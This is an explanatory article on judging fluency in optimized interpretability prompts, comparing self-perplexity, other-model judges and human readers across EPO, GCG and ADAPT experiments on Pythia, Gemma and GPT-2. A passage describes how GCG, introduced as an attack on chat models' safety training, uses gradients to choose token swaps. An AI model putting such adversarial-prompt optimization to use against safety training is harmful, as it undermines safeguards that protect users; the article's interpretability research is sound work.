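# Who should judge whether an optimized prompt is fluent: the model under study, another language model, or people

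## What does it mean to call an optimized prompt fluent?

An optimized prompt is text that a search algorithm assembles to strongly activate a chosen part of a language model. Interpretability researchers use these prompts as evidence of what that part responds to. A search for activation alone tends to produce gibberish made of word fragments and stray punctuation, often in several scripts. Most methods therefore also score each candidate for fluency, meaning how closely it resembles ordinary text. The score usually comes from the model under study, but it could come from another model or from people. These three sources can score the same short prompt differently, and researchers have seldom compared them directly.

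Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, ran such a search on one neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, and one prompt they found for it was "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if". Most English readers would accept the first seven words and stumble at the bracket, since hardly anyone writes "ie" and "example" side by side. Yet the prompt's score, computed from Pythia-12B's own probabilities, is only a tenth of a standard deviation from the average for training text of the same length. The score measures how predictable each token was to Pythia-12B, while a reader judges whether a person would write the prompt.

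### Features and the text that activates them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers called activations, and uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. A feature is any quantity inside the model that we can measure for a given text, such as the output of a single neuron or a particular weighted sum of the activations, called a direction.

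Neurons are hard to study because many respond to several unrelated things. For instance, all sorts of prompts can push the "example" neuron's activation up to about 5, and phrases about examples dominate only above that level. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations through a much wider layer, with a penalty that keeps most of that layer inactive for any given token. Each unit of the wide layer is called an SAE latent, and latents tend to track a single recognizable pattern more often than neurons do. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a public suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and much of the later work on optimized prompts takes its targets from that suite.

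The usual way to find out what a feature responds to is to run the model over a large body of text and list the passages that activate the feature most. This is efficient for thousands of features at once, but it can only find passages that are already in the text. For instance, the "example" neuron also reacts strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which only a very large scan would find. Optimization instead constructs text that strongly activates the feature. It takes more computation per feature, and nothing in the method itself makes the result recognizable to a person as language.

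### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A fluency score needs a number for how expected a text is. A language model supplies a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageable, so researchers add logarithms instead and divide by the length. For a text t of n tokens, the cross-entropy is

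CE(t) = −(1/n) · [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity(t) = e^CE(t)

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 8 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely options.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a model simple enough to work through by hand. It predicts each word from the one before it, using counts of word pairs in questions to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "I" as the first word, 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the sentence ending after "food". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities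 are 1.39, 1.11, 6.81, 0.69 and 0.39. Their mean is 2.08 nats, so the perplexity is 8.0.

Replacing "English" with "Chinese" lowers the perplexity to 5.6, using probabilities from the same counts. Both sentences are equally good English, and the gap exists because people in Berkeley seldom asked the system for English food. We infer fluency from perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a particular model given its training history. Large models have far richer statistics, but their perplexity scores still depend on what they were trained on. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite text to activate chosen features, lists this dependence among the limitations of cross-entropy as a measure of fluency.

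### How the search works

Text optimization is hard because tokens are discrete. An image can be changed by tiny amounts in the direction that raises a neuron's output, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an attack on the safety training of chat models, uses gradients only to propose swaps. It represents each token as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. One backward pass through the model then estimates, for every position in the prompt, how swapping in each vocabulary entry would change the objective. GCG samples some replacements from the most promising entries, runs the model on each resulting prompt to get its true score, keeps the best and repeats.

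The gradient only roughly predicts which swaps will help. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) checked it on SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and found that helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking of the candidates, although the biggest gains clustered near the top. GCG also has no term for fluency, so its output is usually gibberish.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, adds one. Where f(t) is the activation of the feature on prompt t, EPO looks for prompts that maximize

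L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t)

The second part is the fluency penalty. Its multiplier, λ (lambda), sets how much activation the search can give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. The right λ varies from feature to feature and depends on how readable a person wants the result to be, so EPO keeps a population of prompts, each selected under a different λ.

In the published experiments, EPO ran for 300 iterations, starting with a population of eight prompts of 12 random tokens each and using values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. At each iteration, it computed gradients of the full objective, including the penalty, and shortlisted the 512 most promising tokens for each position. It then made 32 variants of each prompt, each differing from its parent by one token. From these 256 variants, it picked the best one for each value of λ to form the next population. The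 same variant could be picked for several values, and the search did substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues forbade this. With one prompt in the population and λ set to zero, EPO reduces to GCG.

A search that swaps one token at a time gets stuck easily. If an important word takes up two tokens, changing either one alone leaves a broken word and a worse score, even when changing both would help. EPO therefore restarts every 30 iterations. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best under that λ, and discards the other seven. The population is worse right after a restart, but within about ten iterations it is typically better than the old one at every level of fluency.

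Three of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues report for the "example" neuron show the effect of λ. The perplexities and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Activation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 32 | 7.34 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 45 | 6.71 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
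| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 2,160 | 10.13 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

At λ = 0.1 the garbled "Longlowball" prompt scores highest by a wide margin, and at λ = 1 it scores lowest. The "ie example, if" prompt cannot score highest at any λ, because "Use this to program" is both more predictable and more activating. The Pareto frontier is the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both predictability and activation. EPO returns this set to the user, who decides how much oddity to accept. Values of λ do not carry over from one study to another, since a feature with activations in the hundreds needs a much larger λ than one that peaks at 10.

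Different models can compute f and CE, provided they divide text into the same tokens, so that both gradients refer to the same vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues call the fluency term "self-cross-entropy", which can be misleading because they allow for a separate scoring model. "Self" is best read as referring to the prompt, whose own tokens are the prediction targets. Their experiments used Pythia-12B to compute both f and CE, so there the term also fits if "self" is taken to mean the model under study. The terminology is clearer if "self-perplexity" is kept for scores from the model under study and "reference-model perplexity" is used for scores from any other model.

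### What counts as a low score

A perplexity of 45 or 2,160 means little without a baseline. Thompson and colleagues measured one on the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. Under Pythia-12B, 12-token slices of the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. Because perplexity is an exponential, each standard deviation multiplies it by three:

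| Position relative to 12-token Pile slices | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the mean | 2.6 | 13 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 40 |
| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | 121 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | 365 |

They treat prompts below 6 nats as within the range of the training text. A single unlikely token can bring a prompt much closer to that limit. In a 12-token prompt, a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8 nats to the total and 1.15 to the average, slightly more than a standard deviation. The rule also has no lower limit, so a prompt at 1 nat would pass even though it is further from the Pile average than one at 6. Repetitive text can score that low.

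An average perplexity of 40 may seem surprisingly high to readers used to the single- or low double-digit values that language models reach on long documents. It is higher because the prompts are short. Cross-entropy is averaged over positions, and early tokens are hard to predict because the model has little context. In a long document, many easier positions follow and bring the average down, but a 12-token prompt ends too soon for that. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on a set of short stories and on Wikipedia articles. They found that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the number of tokens before it, with exponents of about 0.33 for the stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia. At those rates, each doubling of the context removes only about a fifth or a sixth of the uncertainty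 that more context could still remove.

The first token is a special case because nothing precedes it except, in some models, a marker for the start of the text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that larger models predicted better at every position but this one, so a bigger judge is unlikely to help there. A judge can also assign high probability to strange first tokens. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to a Gemma model in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* and found that, after the start marker, the model gave most of the probability to fragments such as "increa" and "secon". These fragments dominated the openings of the optimized prompts until the researchers put the usual chat formatting in front.

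A cut-off in nats therefore applies only to one prompt length and one judge. Thompson and colleagues used 12 tokens, Shabalin and colleagues 20, and Graham and colleagues 36. A score of 6 would be more unusual at 36 tokens than at 12.

### Three jobs for a fluency score

Researchers ask for fluent prompts for different reasons, and a judge that suits one reason may not suit another.

One reason to want a fluent prompt is that a person has to read it to understand the feature, which is hard to do if the prompt is gibberish. For this purpose, people's judgments of fluency are the standard, and a model's score is useful to the extent that it agrees with them.

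Another purpose is to keep the prompt close to text that the model normally processes. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment and reveal more about the underlying mechanisms. A string unlike anything in training may activate a feature through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. The studied model is a reasonable judge for this purpose, because its probabilities estimate what its training text looked like. But text can be typical without being readable. Another prompt for the "example" neuron, "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample", scores 3.89 nats, close to the Pile average. It isn't good prose, but such strings are common in web pages and code. Researchers also sometimes want text that isn't typical. Thompson and colleagues particularly value mildly unusual prompts that combine several triggers, such as "ie for example",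 because they suggest that the neuron responds to each phrase separately. A strict enough fluency penalty would remove these prompts.

The remaining job is to help the search itself. Cardoso and colleagues set out the idea that a fluency penalty might help a search escape poor local optima among nonsense strings and so reach higher activations. They tested this by adding the penalty to GCG on 50 SAE latents, most of them chosen to be difficult, with λ between 0.3 and 9. Larger values of λ gave lower activations across the set. This counts against the idea, at least for a penalty that applies at full strength from the first step; their own method, ADAPT, phases it in gradually. A judge in this role would only need to lead the search somewhere better, even if it were wrong about language. It would also need to use little compute, since a single EPO run at the published settings scores 76,800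 candidate prompts. People can't rate that many prompts during the search, though they can still rate the handful it returns.

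## What happens when the model under study judges its own prompts?

A search that scores tens of thousands of candidates needs a fluency judge that adds little computation. The model under study usually adds the least, because it has to process every candidate anyway. Cardoso and colleagues point out that an SAE latent belongs to one particular model, so no other model can replace it when the search measures the latent's activation. If the same forward pass continues to the output layer, it also gives a probability for each token of the prompt, and those probabilities are enough to calculate self-perplexity.

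### Why researchers use self-perplexity

ADAPT stores the latent's activation and the model's output scores from a single forward pass. The fluency score still takes extra computation, because a search for activation alone could stop at the layer that holds the feature. A second model would add more computation, because it would also have to process every candidate, and it would need its own memory. With Pythia-12B as both the model under study and the fluency judge, Thompson and colleagues could finish an EPO run in about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

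Using one model also guarantees that the activation and the fluency score refer to the same tokens, as EPO's gradient requires.

The model under study can propose tokens as well as score them. ADAPT takes some of its replacement tokens from the model's own predictions at a position instead of from the gradient. These replacements need no backward pass and tend to fit the words before them.

The main theoretical argument for letting the model under study judge its own prompts is that low self-perplexity shows a prompt is ordinary for the model whose behavior the researcher wants to explain. Low perplexity under another model would show only that the prompt is ordinary for that model.

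This argument has two weaknesses. First, a model's probabilities do not accurately describe its training text at every position. Second, the search selects for these errors. If Pythia-12B overestimates the probability of an odd phrase, that phrase has an advantage over an equally activating phrase whose probability is correct. With 76,800 candidates per run, even rare errors have many chances to turn up.

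### What EPO found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons, one in every fifth layer from layer 2 to layer 27, and published every prompt on each Pareto frontier. They also searched for prompts that make the model predict a chosen next word. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The search maximized the logit of the chosen word minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive value means that the chosen word is the model's top prediction. The table gives a selection of the prompts.

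| Target | Prompt | Perplexity | Activation or logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 17 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 30 | 0.13 |
| Neuron in layer 17 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 49 | 2.10 |
| Neuron in layer 17 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 94 | 3.03 |
| Neuron in layer 17 | UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3,596 | 3.54 |
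| Neuron in layer 27 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | 25 | −0.11 |
| Neuron in layer 27 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 29 | 2.27 |
| Neuron in layer 27 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 62 | 3.02 |
| Neuron in layer 27 | naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 1,204 | 4.52 |
| Next word "grand" | Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | 47 | −2.22 |
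| Next word "grand" | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 115 | 3.48 |
| Next word "grand" | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 1,481 | 4.87 |

For the layer 17 neuron, prompts with modest perplexity produce most of the activation. Going from the "Theater" prompt to the "UCLA" prompt adds half a unit of activation and 3.6 nats of cross-entropy. In layer 27, changing the final full stop to "m" raises the activation by 2.4 units and the cross-entropy by only 0.15 nats.

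The low-perplexity prompts score as ordinary text, and many look like scraps of web pages. The table includes what could be a television advertisement, a forum post about a contest and a newspaper photo caption. One of the better-scoring prompts for the "example" neuron, "Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if", resembles technical documentation for a website. A prompt for a layer 2 neuron, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", has a perplexity of 82. It starts inside a bracket and breaks off partway through a word.

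A reader would ask for the rest of the sentence. But Pythia-12B's baseline comes from 12-token slices of the Pile, which also start and stop partway through a text. A scrap of a web page is typical of those slices, so the score is correct by that standard, though it doesn't measure whether the prompt can stand alone.

Some of the wording may also have little to do with the neuron. To see which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how the activation changed. In their examples, the layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. Where a token has no effect on activation, only the fluency penalty influences which token the search chooses. The opening of a prompt for an early-layer neuron may therefore reflect only what Pythia-12B predicts easily.

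### Do these prompts beat real text?

For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts from 60 EPO runs with the 64 passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4 nats, close to the Pile average, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the Pile passages. By calculation, the 60 runs scored about 4.6 million candidates, or 55 million tokens, roughly a ninth of the number scanned in the Pile. Each run also needed backward passes, so EPO reduced computation by less than a factor of nine.

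This is good evidence that a search with self-perplexity can find strongly activating prompts that a large scan misses, but weaker evidence that the prompts are natural. A prompt that scores like ordinary text but activates the neuron more than anything in 500 million tokens might be rare but plausible text, or text whose probability Pythia-12B overestimates. Self-perplexity would be low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

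EPO's advantage over real text also depends on the target. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the activations of each of seven layers and looked for text that lined up with them. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million Pile tokens. When they kept only EPO prompts with cross-entropy below 6 nats, the scan did slightly better, although the two distributions were broadly similar.

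A single run is also unreliable. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the strongest activation at a cross-entropy below 5 nats ranged from 0 to 8.6. A weak result from a single run, such as one of the runs on the six neurons, may mean only that the search got stuck.

### SAE latents in GPT-2 and Gemma

In 2024, Shabalin and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents instead of neurons, again using the studied model's own probabilities for the penalty. Their first attempt, on a GPT-2 Small latent that seemed to respond to text about legalization, produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any passage in their dataset. That dataset had only about 3 million tokens, so its top passage was easier to beat than the top passage in the 500 million tokens used for Pythia.

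They then studied latents in layer 12 of the first-generation Gemma 2B Instruct, a model tuned for chat. Each run kept eight prompts of 20 tokens and tried 128 candidates per prompt in each of 750 iterations, for a total of 768,000 candidates, ten times as many as in the Pythia runs. λ ranged from 1 to 20. Most results matched what the dataset examples suggested, but some changed the interpretation. For example, the prompts for a latent that had seemed to respond to prohibitions were mostly about meetings.

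One latent, for warnings about explicit material, depended on only a few tokens just before it activated. Shabalin and colleagues could easily apply a stronger fluency penalty to it, but the extra context this produced did not help them interpret the latent. This fits the pattern in Pythia's early layers, where the judge largely determines the tokens that the feature ignores.

#### The first-token problem

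Gemma's probabilities were very inaccurate at the start of the prompt, so the optimization kept selecting fragments such as " increa" and " secon" for the first position, even though hardly any real text begins with them.

This version of EPO used Gemma's predictions both to propose candidate tokens and to compute the fluency score, so either use could have led the search to select the fragments. When Shabalin and colleagues stopped using the predictions to propose tokens, the search still selected the fragments, so the fluency penalty alone was enough to produce the problem.

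To see how large the incentive could be, suppose a fragment has a probability of 0.1 in first position and a normal opening word has 0.001. Their surprisals (the negative natural log of each probability) are 2.30 and 6.91 nats. Averaged over 20 tokens, this difference gives the prompt with the fragment a cross-entropy 0.23 nats lower. With λ = 20, the normal word would have to produce 4.6 more units of activation than the fragment to make up for that.

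The chat opening that solved the problem consists of the start-of-text token, a marker that opens the user's turn and the label "user". With it in place, the first tokens made sense but were not diverse. The artifact also shows that the argument from principle fails where the studied model's predictions are poor, because a fragment at that position can be highly probable under the model without being ordinary in its training text.

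#### Fragments later in the prompt

Odd fragments also appeared where the chat opening could not explain them. One latent responded when the same token occurred several times, but a prompt that strongly activated it contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", even though "shenan" appeared only once. A prompt for a latent that responds to "Hmm" contained "unwarran".

Shabalin and colleagues suspected that these latents affect the output directly. Each latent has a direction in the activations, and each token has a direction that the model uses to compute its logit. When the two point the same way, activating the latent raises the token's logit. The researchers noted that the "Hmm" latent had this effect on "unwarran", and thought that "shenan" probably appeared for the same reason.

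This could favor a token in two ways. The latent could make the token more probable and so reduce the fluency penalty, or the token could raise the measured activation by itself. The second is possible because Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to compute output logits, so a token that the latent promotes also enters the model as a vector pointing partly along the latent's direction. Shabalin and colleagues measured activation as the overlap with that direction, without the autoencoder's own correction term. The appearance of "shenan" fits either explanation, and a different judge would change only the penalty.

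### How a feature could lower its own penalty

The effect on the penalty could arise with any judge that contains the feature under study. The following calculation describes what could happen, but the experiments above did not measure this effect.

Suppose a token has probability p after the words before it. The feature becomes active on one of those words and adds δ to the token's logit, leaving all other logits alone. The new probability is

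p′ = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

With p = 0.01 and δ = 2, the probability rises to 0.069. The token's surprisal falls from 4.61 to 2.67 nats. In a 12-token prompt, that lowers the cross-entropy by 0.16 nats. The saving depends on how likely the token was to begin with:

| Starting probability | Surprisal before | Surprisal after adding 2 to the logit | Fall in the 12-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
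| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 7.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Rare tokens get almost the full benefit, and tokens that were already likely get little. The search objective multiplies the reduction in cross-entropy by λ, so at EPO's published settings, a reduction of 0.16 nats counts as much as 0.016 to 1.6 units of activation. If the feature boosted five such tokens in one prompt, the cross-entropy would fall by 0.8 nats, almost a standard deviation of the Pile slices.

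The feature thus enters the objective twice, once as the activation to maximize and once through the probabilities in the penalty. If each unit of activation adds w to the logit of one later token, a small increase in activation is worth

1 + (λ/n)·w·(1 − p)

per unit instead of 1, where n is the prompt length and p is the token's current probability. A feature that makes the chosen token less likely has a negative w, so the penalty works against it. Self-perplexity would then make some features look easier to activate with fluent text, and others harder, according to what they do to the model's predictions.

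A language model predicts each token before processing it, so a latent's activation on one token can lower the fluency penalty only by changing the probabilities of later tokens. ADAPT rewards activation at the last position of the prompt. Activation there can't lower the penalty because no token follows, but the same latent could still lower it by becoming active earlier. One option in ContextBench is to average activation over the whole prompt, which rewards activation at every position and gives the latent more opportunity to lower the penalty.

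A low score can be accurate. Many features help the model predict what comes next, and a feature that raises the probability of "example" after "for" does so because that phrase is common. The score is more likely to be wrong when the search pushes activation above anything in real text, as it did with the "example" neuron. Training adjusted the feature's effect on the output for the activations that occur in the training text, so at higher values the boost may be far too large.

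#### When a second model would score the token differently

A second model's score does not depend on the first model's activations. If the boost came from a peculiarity of the studied model, such as promoting the fragment "shenan", the second model would rate the token as unlikely. If the boost reflected a real regularity of language, the second model would probably have learned it too and would also give the token a high probability. Using the second model as the judge could therefore remove the unjustified part of the boost from the fluency score while leaving most of the justified part.

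This works only if the second model is different enough. For a chat model, the obvious candidate is the base model it was made from, since the two usually share a tokenizer, but they may also share the feature. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, then tested each on the other model's activations. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction raised its loss on Pile text from 1.70 to 1.80 nats, compared with 1.78 for the chat model's own SAE. Much of what the SAEs represent is therefore common to both models, and a peculiar effect on the output could be too.

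The first-generation Gemma 2B was an exception. The base SAE raised its chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12 nats. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights. Their results exclude the small share of activations with extreme sizes, mostly on special tokens, where transfer failed for the other models too.

A researcher could also use the model under study alone to measure how much the feature lowers the prompt's cross-entropy. After the search, they would remove the feature's contribution from the activations and compute the cross-entropy of the same prompt again. A large increase would show that the feature had been improving the prompt's fluency score, but not whether that improvement was justified.

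### Chat-tuned models as judges of plain text

A base model learns to predict text of all kinds. Chat tuning then trains it to answer users as an assistant, which can make it worse at predicting other text. Kissane and colleagues measured cross-entropy on the Pile without chat formatting and found that the size of this effect varies by model. Chat tuning raised the cross-entropy from 1.51 to 1.70 nats for Mistral-7B, from 2.29 to 2.99 for Qwen1.5 0.5B, and from 2.11 to 3.13 for Gemma 2B, which raises Gemma's perplexity from about 8 to 23.

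Using the model under study as the judge causes problems when chat tuning raises the cross-entropy of some kinds of text more than others. If it raised every prompt's cross-entropy by the same amount, the same prompt would still win at each λ.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,024 conversations from Reddit and had each model score both the reply a person had written and one the model had generated.

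| Model | Base: human reply | Base: own reply | Chat: human reply | Chat: own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

Human replies had somewhat lower perplexity than the model's own replies under all four base models, and higher perplexity under all four chat models. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the difference in log perplexity was 2.45 nats per token. A fluency penalty based on that model could strongly favor text in the model's own style over human writing.

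Part of this gap comes from each model scoring its own output. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared published short stories with continuations written by 28 models. When each model did its own scoring, the human text had 2 to 4 times the cross-entropy of the model's text, meaning the model found it less predictable. When one independent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored the continuations of four chat models, the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16.

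The same familiarity could affect optimized prompts when the studied model also proposes their tokens, as in ADAPT and the Gemma experiments, because these prompts are partly the model's own writing. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that, for longer texts, self-perplexity was often lowest for text that a model had mostly written, higher for human text that it had edited, and highest for unedited human text. The paper advises against comparing absolute values across models because each model has its own baseline.

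Sui found that chat tuning barely widened the gap between human and model text for Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Small-24B, whereas Kang and colleagues found a clear change for both. Sui's models continued stories, while Kang and colleagues told the chat models to play a user. The result may therefore depend on the instructions around a text as well as on the model that scores it.

That complicates the chat opening used for Gemma, which fixed the first-token problem by placing the optimized prompt in the user's turn. Chat tuning does not train models to predict what users write, as Kissane and colleagues note. On user instructions from the Alpaca dataset, they measured a cross-entropy of 6.43 nats (a perplexity of about 620) for the chat version of Gemma 2B, and 3.25 nats for the chat version of Mistral-7B on the same kind of text. The instructions are short, which raises both numbers, but length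 can't explain why Gemma's is so much higher.

So Gemma 2B Instruct was a poor predictor of ordinary user messages in the same position where Shabalin and colleagues used it to judge fluency. One could instead read the activation with the chat formatting in place and score the prompt separately as plain text. This would require two forward passes per candidate, even with a single model, and the first-token problem would need a different solution.

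## What changes when a different model is the judge?

The most direct evidence is one sentence from Thompson and colleagues, who found that people could understand the prompts more easily when a larger model computed the cross-entropy, though the search needed more computation. They gave no numbers and did not describe how they compared the prompts. In their published experiments, Pythia-12B was both the model under study and the judge.

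Later work does not seem to have measured the difference. The closest comparison, by Graham and colleagues, kept the same judge and changed the model that rewrites the text. In one of their versions of EPO, a chat model rewrites the candidates every 50 iterations, and they tried both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Mean cross-entropy was 8.46 nats with GPT-4o and 5.38 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini mostly made the text fluent, while GPT-4o also stayed close to the wording that the search had found, as instructed.

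The remark about larger judges could have three explanations. A larger model usually predicts text better, so its score may come closer to a reader's impression. It is also a separate model, so the feature under study can't lower its own penalty. Or the larger judge may just have made the penalty stronger. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.5 nats under a small judge and by 0.8 under a large one. At λ = 5, the penalty separates them by 2.5 units of activation with the small judge and 4 with the large one. Raising λ to 8 would produce the same separation with the small judge.

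The judge's size may also matter less than how well it predicts text. Thompson and colleagues chose Pythia-12B for historical reasons and wrote that they would now consider smaller and more capable models.

### When the judge needs the same tokenizer

EPO requires both models to share a tokenizer only for the gradient step, which shortlists replacement tokens. The later step of selecting which prompts to keep requires only a score for each prompt.

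Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, so Gemma 2 9B could judge prompts for Gemma 2 2B without any change to the method. Pythia-12B is the largest model in its family, so a larger judge for it has to come from another family.

If the tokenizers differ, a researcher can convert each candidate to text and tokenize it again with the judge's tokenizer. The judge can still select prompts in every iteration, or rank only the prompts that the search returns. The counts below follow from EPO's published settings.

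| Role of the judge | Shared tokenizer needed? | Work for the judge in one run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlists tokens and selects prompts | Yes | 76,800 prompts scored and 2,400 gradients | Most computation |
| Selects prompts only | No | 76,800 prompts scored | Has no influence on the shortlist |
| Ranks the final prompts | No | About 8 prompts scored | Can't recover prompts that the search discarded |

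A judge that only selects from a shortlist of tokens is limited by what the shortlist contains. If the shortlist comes from the activation gradient alone, it may contain few tokens that fit the surrounding words. Taking some candidates from the studied model's own predictions, as ADAPT does, would help.

Ranking the final prompts takes so little computation that even a very large model can be the judge. By then, though, self-perplexity has already determined which prompts were kept. A compromise would be to save every strongly activating prompt from the run, including the discarded ones, and have the second judge rank them all at the end.

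### When the judge scores different tokens

Converting a prompt to text and back can change its tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, which Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, call the canonical encoding. Other sequences of tokens can spell the same text, but they never occur in training data. Vieira and colleagues give these examples from GPT-2's tokenizer:

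| Non-canonical tokens | Text | Canonical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| th + e | the | the |
| tha + n + ks | thanks | thanks |
| Th + ing | Thing | T + hing |
| Th + inging | Thinging | T + hing + ing |

GPT-2's tokenizer explains the last two rows. It starts from single bytes and merges pairs in a fixed order, so it doesn't always find the longest possible piece, and re-encoding can make a sequence longer.

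EPO can put any vocabulary entry in any position, so it can build non-canonical sequences, which the model's tokenizer would not produce from the same text. For example, it might measure the activation on "tha", "n" and "ks" while a judge with another tokenizer scores the ordinary word "thanks". If someone pasted the prompt into the studied model, its tokenizer would also encode "thanks" in the usual way, and the activation might be different.

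Self-perplexity gives some protection against this. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 ways to encode "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary, and the model concentrates its probability on the canonical one. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also reports that the canonical encoding is in practice the most likely, and that its probability is close to the total for the text. A non-canonical prompt therefore usually gets a higher fluency penalty when the judge scores the actual tokens. A judge that receives only the text gives every encoding of it the same score, so switching to one removes the penalty that steers the search away from non-canonical prompts.

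*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that language models perform fairly well on ordinary tasks when given non-canonical input. That is only weak reassurance here, because a model can still answer correctly when one feature's activation has changed. For example, a feature that responds to the token "thanks" may not respond when the word is split into three tokens.

Vieira and colleagues describe a round-trip test that avoids the problem. It decodes the tokens to text, encodes the text again and compares the result with the original tokens. A search could reject every candidate that changes. The test doesn't need to run a language model, so it adds little computation to the search.

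### Comparing scores from different tokenizers

Per-token perplexities from two tokenizers are not comparable, because each model divides its total by a different number of tokens. Suppose two models score the same sentence of 40 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 8 |
| Cross-entropy per token | 3.5 nats | 4.2 nats |
| Perplexity | 33 | 67 |
| Total for the sentence | 35.0 nats | 33.6 nats |
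| Bits per character | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Model B has twice the perplexity but assigns the sentence about four times the probability, since e^(35.0 − 33.6) is 4.1. Its perplexity is higher only because it splits the sentence into fewer, longer tokens.

Bits per character corrects this by dividing the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per character = total in nats / (number of characters × ln 2)

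Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Many researchers count bytes instead of characters, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the equivalent formula, which is tokens per byte times cross-entropy per token, divided by ln 2. The two measures agree for plain English text, where each character takes one byte, but accented letters and symbols such as ® take more.

Measuring fluency per character instead of per token can also change which prompt a single judge ranks higher. EPO fixes the number of tokens, so its prompts vary in character count. Under Pythia-12B, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" has a slightly lower perplexity than "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" (29 against 32). But the first prompt has 39 characters and the second has 59, which works out to about 1.5 bits per character for the first and about 1.0 for the second. Ranking by bits per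 character would therefore favor prompts with long words.

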